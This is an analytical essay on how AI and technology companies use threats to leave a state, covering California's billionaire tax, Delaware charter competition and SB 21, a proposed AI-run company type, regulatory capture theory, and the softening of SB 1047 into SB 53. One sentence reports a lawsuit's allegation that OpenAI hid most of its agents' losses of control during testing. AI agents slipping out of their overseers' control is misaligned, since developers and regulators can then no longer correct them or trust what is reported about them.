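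In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's conversion to a for-profit business. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave, and the next month it promised the state it would stay. Moving probably would not have solved the company's problem, because California already supervised its charitable assets.

In May 2020 Elon Musk threatened to move Tesla's headquarters out of California after county health officials kept its Fremont factory closed during the pandemic. He carried out the threat the following year, moving the headquarters to Austin. But the factory stayed in Fremont, and in 2023 Tesla opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. In 2024 Musk announced that SpaceX would move its head office from Hawthorne, near Los Angeles, to Texas. He blamed a law about whether schools must tell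 parents about a child's gender identity, which did not regulate rockets or AI.

Many of SpaceX's employees remained in California after the company moved its head office out of the state. When SpaceX went public in June 2026 at a valuation of around $2.5 trillion, RTTNews expected California to gain tax revenue from them. Even Musk keeps the headquarters of xAI, which SpaceX now owns, in Palo Alto, so the location must be very valuable to a developer. His moves did have legal consequences, since SpaceX is no longer "at home" in California for the purposes of court jurisdiction, but the state kept most of the tax revenue from the company's staff there.

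### The billionaire tax of 2026

Proposition 40, which Californians voted on in November 2026, gave some founders a much stronger reason to leave than any safety law has. It would have taken 5% of the net worth of every billionaire living in the state on January 1, 2026, with real estate and pensions generally exempt. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (*Proposition 40*, 2026), 90% of the money would have gone to health care.

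Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, began moving out before the cutoff, as the model would have predicted. Lake (2026) reports in *Larry Page could dodge nearly $15 billion in taxes after leaving California* that Page spent $173 million on homes in Miami and could have avoided nearly $15 billion in tax by moving in time. The possible saving was more than 80 times what he paid for the homes. Croucher (2026) reports in *California's Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox* that Brin bought a $42 million home on the Nevada side of Lake Tahoe.

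Economists disagreed sharply about how much such departures would cost the state. The table gives the three main estimates.

| Estimate | One-time revenue | Lost income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Boll, Saez and Zucman | About $100 billion | Comparatively minor |
| Legislative Analyst's Office | Tens of billions of dollars | Probably less than $1 billion a year |
| Jaros and Rauh | About $30 billion | $1 billion to $3.5 billion a year |

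Benjamin Jaros and Joshua Rauh, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, estimated that nearly 30% of the wealth subject to the tax had already left California (Lin, 2026, *Billionaires fleeing California could turn a $30 billion tax windfall*). Seven people who had publicly moved out held about $540 billion. Jaros and Rauh calculated that the tax would make California $38.9 billion worse off in today's money. They ran 100,000 simulations with different assumptions, and 85% showed a loss.

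That result relies on the departures being permanent. At the middle of Jaros and Rauh's range, California would lose about $2.25 billion of income tax a year. Over ten years it would lose $22.5 billion, less than the $30 billion they expected the tax to raise, so the losses exceed the gains only if they continue for longer. Boll and colleagues object that it is inconsistent to treat the tax as one-time and the migration as permanent, since some billionaires might return and new ones would appear. Saez had advised on the design of the tax, so he was not neutral, but the objection is fair. Economists who worked on the measure also argue that some people who announced a move, including Brin, were probably still California residents for tax purposes on the cutoff date.

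Both sides were arguing about a fairly small group of taxpayers. Boll and colleagues estimate that billionaires paid 2.4% of California's income tax between 2023 and 2025, or roughly $3.2 billion a year. Page and Brin paid no California income tax on their shares in Google's parent company in 2019, 2020 and 2023, because they sold none and received no dividends. Tax on the stock pay of employees at the ten technology companies is more than four times what the billionaires paid. California's budget can survive the departure of Google's founders much more easily than that of the company's engineers, and Google's headquarters stayed in Mountain View.

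The threat of departures affected the politics well before anyone voted. In June, the measure's backers offered Newsom a 2% tax instead of 5%, seeking a deal, according to Accounting Today's *California billionaire tax backers float lower rate in push for deal* (2026). Newsom still opposed the measure, arguing that billionaires could avoid the tax by leaving the state. This is clearer evidence of that effect than the veto of SB 1047, because here the governor cited possible departures as a reason.

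Voters rejected Proposition 40, but it is hard to say how much the fear of departures influenced them. The main group against it raised $333.1 million, including $102 million from Brin (ABC News, *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects*, 2026). Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one (Hong, *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*, 2026). A campaign of that size might have won even if every billionaire had promised to stay. On the same ballot, voters made permanent the higher income tax rates on the top 2% of earners, who can also move. So Californians were willing to tax people who could leave, at least at rates those people were already paying.

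They also passed Proposition 42, which amends the state constitution to ban new taxes on stocks, business stakes and other assets. Critics say the ban could also cover taxes on capital gains (Wallace, 2026, *Sergey Brin's $102 million helped sink California's billionaire tax*). The state now has fewer ways to replace the income tax it collects from well-paid technology workers, so it will probably remain dependent on them.

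### Why a bluff can still change a law

People who want stricter rules often dismiss AI developers' threats to leave as bluffs, and they have a good case. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all still had their headquarters in California in 2026, with SB 53 in force. OpenAI warned in 2024 that engineers would leave California, but in 2025 the company promised to stay there.

A company that gets what it wants has no reason to leave. If California drops a bill after a company threatens to leave, and the company stays, nobody learns whether it would have left. A long record with very few departures could therefore mean that the threats were empty or that they worked. Only cases where a host ignored a threat can show which, and there are hardly any for frontier AI.

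A host may also give way to a threat that it thinks is probably empty. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state collects $800 million a year in tax from one company's employees and is considering a rule worth $30 million a year to its residents. If the state believes there is a 5% chance that the rule would drive the company and its staff away, the expected loss is $40 million a year, and a legislator who looked only at the state's interests would drop the rule. The same is true at any probability above 3.75%. The company therefore only has to keep legislators from being sure that it will stay, which is easy when it alone knows how much its location is worth to it. Banks can use the same tactic, as UBS did in Switzerland.

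A company's threats to leave become somewhat less credible if it keeps making them and staying. The state can also make such threats less plausible by writing rules that a company cannot escape by moving. In June 2026, for example, California extended its sales tax to downloaded software, a change that Stan (2026), in *California will tax downloaded software for the first time*, says should raise about $900 million. The tax applies to sales in California, so a software company cannot avoid it by moving its office to Nevada.

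Safety rules can partly follow the same principle, as SB 53's publication duties do. But a company that moved its researchers out of California would escape the whistleblower protections, and also any right of the state to inspect its laboratory or question its engineers before it releases a model. The powers California has only because it hosts the companies are therefore the most vulnerable to a threat to leave.

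## Race to the bottom or to the top: Delaware and company law

Because moving a charter costs so little, company law offers the longest record of how the threat of exit affects a host's rules. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the charter state's law governs disputes between shareholders and directors. Suppose a software company has all its employees in Ohio and a charter from Delaware. If its shareholders sue the directors for paying too much for a rival, an Ohio court will apply Delaware law, but it will apply Ohio law if the company pollutes an Ohio river. The company can therefore choose its company law independently of nearly all the other laws that apply to it.

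A company usually changes its state of incorporation by setting up a subsidiary in the new state and merging into it, which requires a recommendation from the board and the votes of at least a majority of the shares (Kahan 2014, *The State of State Competition for Incorporations*). Between 1991 and 2001, 373 companies did this. According to Simmons (2021), in *The Federal Option*, more than 60% of American public companies have Delaware charters, which makes a state of about a million people the country's main regulator of company law.

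### The argument between Cary and Winter

In 1974 William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that the freedom to choose a charter had started a "race for the bottom". His argument has three premises:

1. Managers decide where a company takes its charter, although shareholders own the company.
2. States want the fees that charters bring in, so they write laws to please the people who make that decision.
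3. The shareholders who bear the cost of a lax law mostly live in other states and cannot vote out the legislators who passed it.

If all three are true, the most successful state will be one whose law favors managers, and other states will have to loosen their own laws or lose companies. Cary thought Delaware had become that state.

Ralph Winter, then a law professor at Yale, replied in 1977 that Cary had overlooked share prices. Suppose a company has a billion shares that would sell for $100 each under a good law, and it takes a charter in a state whose law lets managers waste $2 billion. Investors who understand the law will pay only $98. The company then raises less money from each new share it sells and falls behind better-governed rivals. It also becomes a bargain for a buyer who would replace the managers. Winter concluded that managers who want to keep their jobs will choose a law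 that shareholders like, and that states competing for fees will race to the top to supply it.

The lower price protects only people who buy shares after the company has chosen its charter. Anyone who already owns shares when the law gets worse takes the loss.

Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School accepts that competition between states works well enough for much of company law. In *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002) expect it to fail where a rule moves a lot of value from shareholders to managers. Their main example is a law that makes hostile takeovers harder, which protects managers' jobs but can deprive shareholders of a good offer for their shares. According to Kahan, Bebchuk's position is that managers will choose such a law only if the damage to the company is not too large compared with their own benefit.

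A simple inequality shows where that limit lies. A manager prefers the lax law when

B > sL + D

where B is what the law is worth to the manager personally, L is the company value that it destroys, and s is the fraction of the company that the manager owns. D is what the manager expects to lose from the market's reaction, for example through a greater chance of dismissal.

Suppose a chief executive owns 1% of a company worth $10 billion. A law that cuts the company's value by 1% destroys $100 million, and the executive loses $1 million. If a safer job is worth $5 million to the executive, the market's reaction would have to cost the executive more than $4 million to change the decision. A law that cut the company's value by 10% would cost the executive $10 million, which is enough reason to reject it even without a market reaction. So managers have good reason to reject a terrible law but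 may well accept a moderately bad one. Takeover laws are a particular problem for Winter's argument, because the market's reaction hurts executives largely through the threat of a takeover, and those laws reduce that threat.

Shareholders could still vote against a move to another state that hurts them. Bebchuk has argued that they often know too little about how the move would affect the value of their shares, so they cannot price it or vote on it properly. Kahan thinks this objection has weakened, since institutions such as pension funds raised their share of stock ownership from 14% in 1965 to 50% in 2008 and can pay for expert advice on how to vote. But shareholders can vote on a move only if managers propose one, and managers who like their present state can choose not to.

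### Whether other states want the business

Cary and Winter both assumed that states compete for charters. Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, checked what a state would gain by winning. They calculated the yearly tax that a hypothetical public company with $600 million in assets would pay each state for a charter if it did no business there. Delaware would collect $150,000 and Georgia $5,000. Every other state would collect less than $1,000, with $20 for California and nothing for Texas.

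Nevada already had a reputation as Delaware's leading rival. About 200 public companies with head offices elsewhere had Nevada charters, and each paid a yearly report fee of $85, which brought the state at most $17,000 a year. Kahan and Kamar concluded that no state except Delaware was seriously trying to attract public companies. Delaware's head start discouraged new rivals, and politicians in other states had goals besides charter revenue.

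Romano disagrees in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (2014). She points out that states keep revising their company laws after losing local firms to Delaware, which would be odd if they did not care. She also argues that Delaware has to behave as if it had rivals, because other states could start competing at any time. This seems right, at least about Delaware's own conduct. The threat of exit can put pressure on a host as long as its companies have somewhere else to go, even if that place earns almost nothing from them.

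### What a Delaware charter is worth to shareholders

Economists have tried to settle the argument between Cary and Winter by comparing companies. In *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?*, Daines (2001) compared companies from 1981 to 1996 using Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. After allowing for differences such as size, industry and profitability, he found that Delaware companies had a higher ratio than companies chartered elsewhere. Romano puts the difference at about 5%. Delaware companies were also more likely to receive takeover bids.

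Bebchuk and colleagues point out that the advantage was unstable in Daines's own figures, falling from 12% in 1986 to 5% in 1987 and rising from 4% in 1991 to 12% in 1992. Delaware law changed far too little in those years to explain such swings. They suspect that Delaware attracts different kinds of companies, whose shares investors favor more in some years than in others for reasons unrelated to law.

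Subramanian (2002), in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, refined Daines's method and found a much smaller effect. Delaware companies were worth 2–3% more from 1991 to 1996 and not significantly more afterwards. In the published version (2004), he found the effect only in small companies. Larger companies, which made up 98% of his sample by size, showed none in any year from 1991 to 2002.

Other researchers have measured how a company's share price changes when it announces that it will reincorporate in another state. Romano reviews eight such studies and reports an average gain of 1.28%, with none finding that shareholders lost. This method avoids comparing different kinds of companies, but firms often reincorporate just before a merger or another big change, so investors may be reacting to that. Romano found that the gains did not differ significantly depending on what else the company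 planned, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A more basic problem with all these comparisons, as Bebchuk and colleagues argue, is that being the best of the competing states does not show that competition has improved the law. Suppose, to use invented figures, that competition has led every state to pass takeover laws that cost shareholders 5%, while Delaware's experienced judges are worth 2% to them. Researchers would find that Delaware companies were worth 2% more than others and might call it a race to the top. Yet shareholders in Delaware companies would be 3% worse off than without the competition, and shareholders elsewhere 5% worse off.

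Romano concedes that takeover laws are the best evidence for Cary's side. The largest study she cites, by Jonathan Karpoff and Paul Malatesta, covered 40 such laws in 26 states and found that share prices fell about 0.4% on news of them. Bebchuk and colleagues add that states with more of these laws keep more of their local companies. However, Romano cites later studies that found no such link once they also accounted for the quality of a state's courts and the flexibility of its laws.

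Nevada's law protects managers much more than Delaware's does, but it has not clearly hurt shareholders. *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value* (Eldar 2017) found no convincing evidence that a Nevada charter lowers a company's share price. *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law* (Eldar and Magnolfi) studied companies' choices between 1995 and 2013 and concluded that most firms dislike laws that shield managers, and that Nevada had grown by attracting small firms that did not mind them. But Romano reports a study by Michal Barzuza and David Smith in which Nevada companies had to correct their published accounts more often than similar Delaware companies.

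On the whole, competition for charters does not seem to have badly harmed shareholders. Delaware may have helped them a little in some periods, but the evidence does not support a confident claim that it still does.

### The promise that dependence makes

Romano explains Delaware's long lead differently. A company that takes a state's charter may deal with that state for decades. It pays the state every year, and the state can change the law at any time. The company can hardly sue over a bad law, so it needs some other reason to trust the state.

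Delaware has reason not to turn against companies because it cannot afford to lose the revenue from chartering them. That revenue averaged 17% of the state's taxes between 1966 and 2000, and the share has grown since. A state this small would struggle to replace the money. In Romano's words, Delaware is "a hostage to its success". If it turned against companies, they would leave, and the state would have less to spend on schools and roads.

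Delaware has also invested in institutions that would be worth little to it without its charter business. Its Court of Chancery hears company disputes without a jury, and the court's judges have built up a large body of decisions that lawyers use to predict how the next case will go. State clerks process company filings quickly. The state constitution also requires a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature to change the corporation code. New Jersey was the leading charter state until it tightened its law in the early twentieth century, and companies then moved to Delaware. The two-thirds rule makes it harder for Delaware to tighten its own law in the same way.

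Delaware has made this commitment to the companies, and it is credible because the state loses revenue if they are unhappy enough to leave. It may also reassure investors, insofar as Winter was right that managers have to choose a law investors like. But it offers nothing to a person whom a Delaware company injures, because Delaware loses no revenue if, for example, the company spills chemicals in Ohio.

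Romano's argument implies that the more a host depends on an industry, the more the industry can trust it not to become hostile, and the less reason outsiders have to expect strict enforcement when it would be expensive. California's tax revenue from AI may well reassure OpenAI and Anthropic that the state will not try to drive them out, but it also gives a hospital in another state reason to doubt that California will enforce its rules strictly against them.

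The two-thirds rule also protects companies more than anyone else, because they can usually find enough legislators to block a change they oppose. When they want a change, a two-thirds majority may be easy to find.

### Musk's pay and Delaware's response

In 2018 Tesla's board and shareholders approved a pay package for Elon Musk that was eventually worth about $56 billion. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued. In January 2024 the Court of Chancery cancelled the package. The judge found that Musk had effectively controlled the negotiation and that Tesla had not told shareholders enough about his ties to the directors who were supposed to be bargaining with him.

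The court did well by the tests that apply to any host. It ruled against the head of one of the most valuable companies in the world, in favor of shareholders who mostly lived outside Delaware. The judges do not have to balance the state budget, which may have made that ruling easier.

Musk responded by telling people "never incorporate your company in the state of Delaware". SpaceX moved its charter to Texas the next month. In June 2024 Tesla's shareholders voted to move there too, and voted a second time for his pay. The court ruled that December that the new vote could not validate the package. Early in 2025 the press reported that Meta was also considering leaving. Delaware officials began to worry about a general exodus, which people called "DExit".

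*Should Corporate Law Go Private?* (Lund and Talley, 2025) describes how the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger assembled a team over a weekend in February 2025 to rewrite parts of the state's corporation code. At the time, the firm was representing Musk and Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, in shareholder lawsuits. A committee of the state bar association normally examines such proposals first, but the drafters bypassed it. The resulting bill, SB 21, passed with far more than the two-thirds majority it needed and became law in March.

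SB 21 made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals between a company and the person who controls it. Before, such a deal was fully protected only if both independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders had properly approved it. Delaware's Supreme Court had confirmed that rule less than a year earlier. Under SB 21, either approval is enough for most deals. The law also excludes anyone with less than a third of the votes from counting as a controlling shareholder. Musk was below that threshold when Tesla's board approved his pay, with about 22% of the company. SB 21 also limits which company records shareholders can inspect before they sue.

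The new rules also applied to past conduct, unless a lawsuit over it had already begun. Winter's argument depends on investors being able to pay less for shares under a worse law, but people who had bought shares under the old rules could not do that.

Companies then won two more victories in the Delaware Supreme Court. In December 2025 the court restored Musk's pay, ruling that cancelling it was too extreme because it left him with nothing for six years of work. Early in 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, it upheld SB 21 against claims that the legislature had taken away the Court of Chancery's constitutional powers and wrongly changed the rules for past deals. Both decisions may have been correct, and neither shows that the judges were afraid of losing companies. But the decisions also aren't evidence that the court is willing to be firm with companies, because a court that was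 afraid of losing them would have reached the same results.

Delaware's rivals were changing their laws at the same time. In May 2025, Texas and Nevada passed laws that help directors defend themselves against shareholders. The table compares some of the main rules.

| | Delaware | Texas | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares needed to sue on the company's behalf | Any number | A listed company may require up to 3% | Any number |
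| When directors usually have to pay damages | Disloyalty or bad faith; carelessness too, unless the charter excludes it | Fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers | Fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law |
| Court for company disputes | Court of Chancery | Business Court, opened in 2024 | Business judges within the ordinary trial courts |

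Tesla quickly adopted the 3% requirement. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is $30 billion of shares. Tornetta, who held nine shares, would not have met the requirement.

Texas therefore seems to be competing in a way that Kahan and Kamar did not see in 2002, though probably not for the fees. A state may instead want prestige, legal work, or a better chance of attracting a head office later. Lund and Talley suggest that states now offer different laws to attract different companies. A founder who wants freedom from lawsuits may prefer Texas, while a company that often needs new investors may do better under a law that investors trust.

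Few companies have left Delaware so far. Besides Musk's companies, the best-known departures include Dropbox, Roblox, Tripadvisor and The Trade Desk, which moved to Nevada, and Coinbase, which announced in November 2025 that it would move to Texas. Several have a founder or another shareholder with a great deal of voting power. Meta kept its Delaware charter. In mid-2026 more than 2 million companies still had their legal home in Delaware, according to the local news site Spotlight Delaware. Most are small private businesses, however, so the total could keep rising even if the state lost many of its largest public companies.

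Nobody can tell how many more companies would have left Delaware without SB 21. Lund and Talley say that the fear of DExit had "sketchy empirical support" and that the reforms did not improve Delaware's competitive position. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What the Past Can Teach Us About SB 21 and the Threat* likewise argues that history makes an exodus less likely than the bill's supporters said. Coinbase announced that it would leave eight months after SB 21 passed, so the concession did not satisfy every company.

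The speed of Delaware's response probably matters more to other hosts than the number of companies that left. The state rewrote a central part of its law within weeks because officials feared that a few prominent companies would start a trend, even though charter revenue had not collapsed and no single company pays much of it.

### Delaware's proposal for companies run by AI

In 2026 Delaware officials proposed a new kind of company that an AI agent would manage. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) sets out the plan. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, which is leading the state's partnership with industry on the project, so both have an interest in it.

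An artificial intelligence company, or AIC, could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. It would have one owner, called a member, who would have to give it enough capital. In return, the member would not have to pay the company's debts, unless the member failed to fund it properly or used it for fraud or a deliberate violation of law. An AI agent would run the company's daily business, and the company would have to keep a log of its activities.

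AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies test something new under special rules. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the attorney general and the chief justice of the state's Supreme Court would decide which ones to admit. An AIC would have to tell the people it deals with that it is part of a test and how to complain. Officials could suspend it or ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve it. Consumer protection and criminal law would still apply. The program would exclude banking and end after 30 months.

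Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that people will use AI agents to run businesses anyway, and that a ban would push them offshore, where no court could reach them. Their point about accountability is reasonable, because it is easier to sue a registered company with some money than to find out who set up an anonymous piece of software.

According to Spotlight Delaware, Patibanda-Sanchez told a June 2026 meeting that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Under the proposal, applicants could ask for an exemption from any Delaware regulation. The main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, is a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger, the firm behind the first draft of SB 21. When asked whether an AIC could run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough" but did not believe a company would do it in the real world. Legislators are not due to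 consider the proposal until 2027.

The amount of capital an AIC must hold is the important detail for people outside Delaware. Suppose an AIC has $2 million and its agent causes $50 million of damage to a business in Oregon. If the committee had accepted $2 million as adequate and the owner had broken no rules, the business could be left with $48 million in losses. Courts in other states normally respect the limits on an owner's liability that come with a company's charter, although they might hesitate over an entity this unusual. Delaware would collect the fee and set the capital requirement, while people in other states could bear much of the risk.

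### People who own no shares

Romano thinks company law has no significant effects on people outside a company, because it governs the relationship between managers and shareholders. This is one reason she is comfortable with states competing. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026) points out that scholars have written almost nothing about how the choice of charter state might make a company more or less likely to break the law, even though many corporate disasters, such as mine explosions and aircraft crashes, involve illegal conduct.

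Boeing shows how a charter can matter to outsiders. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing's shareholders sued its directors in Delaware, where the company was chartered, for failing to oversee safety. They built their case using their right to inspect company records, which SB 21 later narrowed. The Court of Chancery let the main claim go ahead in 2021, and the directors' insurers then agreed to pay $237.5 million. The money went to Boeing rather than to the victims' families, but the threat of such lawsuits gives directors a reason to pay attention to safety.

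Delaware law sets the duties of the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the state's attorney general had a say in OpenAI's restructuring. If a frontier developer reincorporated in a state where directors faced less legal risk for ignoring safety warnings, people who own no shares in it could be in greater danger.

Share prices would not necessarily fall if the move made accidents more likely. Suppose it raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 2%, which adds $100 million a year of expected harm. Suppose also that the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, because most victims could not prove what had caused their losses or because the company ran out of money. Shareholders would then expect to lose an extra $10 million a year. If the new charter saved the company $30 million a year in legal costs and delays, they would be $20 million a year better off, and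 the share price should rise. The other $90 million of expected harm would fall on people who owned no shares, so the share price would not reflect it. A researcher who looked only at share prices would count the move as evidence of a race to the top.

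## Capture: how an industry shapes the rules of its host

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) reserves the term "regulatory capture" for cases where an industry, by its own "intent and action", repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. People also use the term for almost any rule that a company likes. Many would apply it to Delaware's SB 21, which began as a draft from a law firm that was representing Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

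That definition excludes a legislator who checks a company's argument and sincerely agrees with it, because the resulting rule may well be the best one for the public. It also excludes lobbying alone, since companies lobby against many bills that pass anyway. A governor who weakens a safety bill because he wants more jobs in the state is excluded too, if the industry did nothing to influence his decision.

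The governor's case is difficult for a host because growth is part of what its residents want. A weak safety rule might be good for Californians, who get the jobs, even if it is bad for people elsewhere, who get only the risk. So anyone who says AI companies have captured California has to explain which public has lost out.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it entirely, and weak when the industry has reduced the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Earlier writers mostly worried that companies would obtain rules to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when an industry instead obtains weaker rules or laxer enforcement. Critics have accused AI companies of seeking both.

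### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of voters

In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A government can restrict a company's rivals in ways the company cannot. In the early 1930s, for example, railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

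Voters put up with such rules because each loses very little. Stigler estimated that limits on oil imports cost Americans $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 each. Few people would study oil policy to save $25, but the limits were worth about $2.5 billion a year to the industry. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a small group with a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large one. A politician who refuses the industry's request therefore faces determined opposition from it and gets little credit from voters, since most of those who benefit never notice.

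AI safety rules fit this pattern well. A handful of developers bear nearly all the cost, and the benefit is a slightly lower chance of disaster for everyone else.

In 1976 another economist, Sam Peltzman, softened the theory. He pointed out that a politician who gives an industry everything it wants will eventually lose more votes than the industry's support is worth, so the industry usually gets only part of it. His version implies that rules tend to become stricter when voters start paying attention, as they have with AI.

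### What only the company knows

A company can also benefit when its regulator lacks information or withholds it. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models a legislature that depends on an agency for information about a company. For example, the agency might discover that a utility's costs are lower than the legislature believes. If it reports this, the legislature will cut the utility's prices, and the company will lose, say, $50 million. The company would therefore pay up to that much for the agency's silence, perhaps by offering its officials good jobs later.

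*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* concludes that an interest group has more power when it gains from keeping the legislature poorly informed. The legislature can respond by rewarding officials for what they report, or by designing the rules so that a company has less to lose from those reports.

Rewards for officials look inadequate next to the sums at stake in AI. If an inspector's report would delay a model and cost its developer $100 million, the developer could afford to offer the inspector far more than any government salary. Usually, though, a developer has no need to bribe an inspector, because the government has not found out about the problem. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI did not publicly disclose most of its losses of control over agents during testing. Legislators who know they lack expertise also tend to ask the people who have it, and *Law Proofing the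 Future* points out that these are often the dominant companies.

### When regulators think like the industry

Officials may favor an industry without expecting any reward. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) argues that regulators are more likely to accept a view from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, or people they know socially. In one experiment Kwak describes, participants took a trivia quiz, then researchers labeled some of them "stars", effectively at random. Other participants offered the stars more money in a bargaining game, although trivia skill was irrelevant to the game.

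Kwak thinks something similar happened with American bank regulators before the 2008 financial crisis. Many saw their job as keeping the financial system efficient, and moved easily between government and banking. When staff from a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010, an official from its usual regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to an executive who had mistaken the official for one of the visitors.

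This kind of influence is very hard to prove, as Kwak admits, because people can nearly always give respectable reasons for their beliefs. Before the crisis, many economists sincerely thought lighter regulation would make credit cheaper.

### Influence that needs no lobbying

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1977 that business has a "privileged position" in politics even when it asks for nothing. Voters judge politicians partly by jobs and public services, which depend on private investment. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it generally can't order one to invest. Politicians therefore avoid policies they expect to frighten investors, sometimes before any company has heard of the idea. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* gives the example of Musk's dealings with the German state of Brandenburg, where Tesla built a factory.

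The political scientist Tasha Fairfield found that companies' success in blocking higher taxes on the rich in Latin America varied a great deal. As she explains in Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power in Latin America*, it depended on how much officials feared losing investment and how well business had organized politically.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has spoken openly about how much the state gains from AI. "Where do you think this money comes from?" he asked an interviewer, according to Claims Journal's *AI Regulation Battle Looms in California Despite Trump Threats*. Industry lobbyists also remind him of these gains. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group whose backers include OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said he didn't understand why legislators would "harm the golden goose".

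If Newsom weakened a bill only because he worried about the budget, that would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, but the result for a hospital in another state would be the same. The usual remedies for capture would not help much either, because a governor would still need tax revenue from the industry even if the state banned corporate donations and stopped officials from taking jobs in the industry.

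### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss think that people allege capture far too easily. They would require someone who alleges it to do the following:

- Define the public interest in a way that others could dispute and possibly disprove.
- Show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and had enough influence to explain a good part of it.

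Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture requires more than evidence that a company had a motive or benefited. In 1892, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission, because the commission could be "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it shows only what Olney expected to happen. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases.

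The public interest is the hardest part of capture to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the aims that a legislature has written into law. That works for judging an agency that fails to enforce a statute, but not when the industry may have shaped the statute itself. Whether it did is the main question about AI laws so far. California has another benchmark, the 2025 report on frontier AI by experts whom Governor Newsom chose.

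### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's main bills on frontier AI. The legislature passed the first, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Newsom signed the second, SB 53, in September 2025.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; large developers must publish and follow their own safety framework |
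| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut a model down completely | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, then 30% | $1 million |

SB 53 greatly reduced the penalties proposed in SB 1047. For a developer that spent $1 billion on computing for a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times SB 53's maximum. However, those penalties would have applied only to violations that had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety.

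OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all lobbied against SB 1047, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025). Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also asked Newsom to veto it, complaining that it focused on extreme scenarios and ignored problems such as misinformation and discrimination. Wiener said it was the only time members of Congress had lobbied against one of his bills. But AI companies were divided. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener made several of them, including dropping a proposed new state agency. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill.

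The New Republic says the congressional letter "worked", but the only evidence is that the veto came afterward. Newsom's main stated objection, that SB 1047 singled out models by size, can't explain why he vetoed it and signed SB 53, because SB 53 also singles out models by size. A more likely explanation is that SB 53 demanded much less of developers. The texts of the two bills can't show whether he preferred SB 53 because of lobbying, fear for the state's revenue or an honest belief that SB 1047 went too far.

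After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to lead a study of frontier AI. One was the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly criticized SB 1047. The New Republic points out that she runs an AI company worth $1 billion whose investors include Andreessen Horowitz. Another was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had written a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. Li's business ties are a reasonable concern, but the group's report argued for independent assessment of AI models, which much of the industry resisted.

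The strongest evidence of capture is the removal of an independent audit requirement from SB 53. Wiener added the requirement in July 2025 but dropped it later in the session. A legislative committee recorded that he dropped it to meet the concerns of the bill's opponents, who were mainly business and technology groups.

Even so, this does not quite meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, which also requires the industry to have knowingly pushed the law away from the public interest. The opponents could say that very few auditors were competent to examine a frontier model and poor audits would give people false confidence. If this was capture, it was the weak kind, because people still learn more about frontier models with SB 53 than without it.

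### New York's RAISE Act

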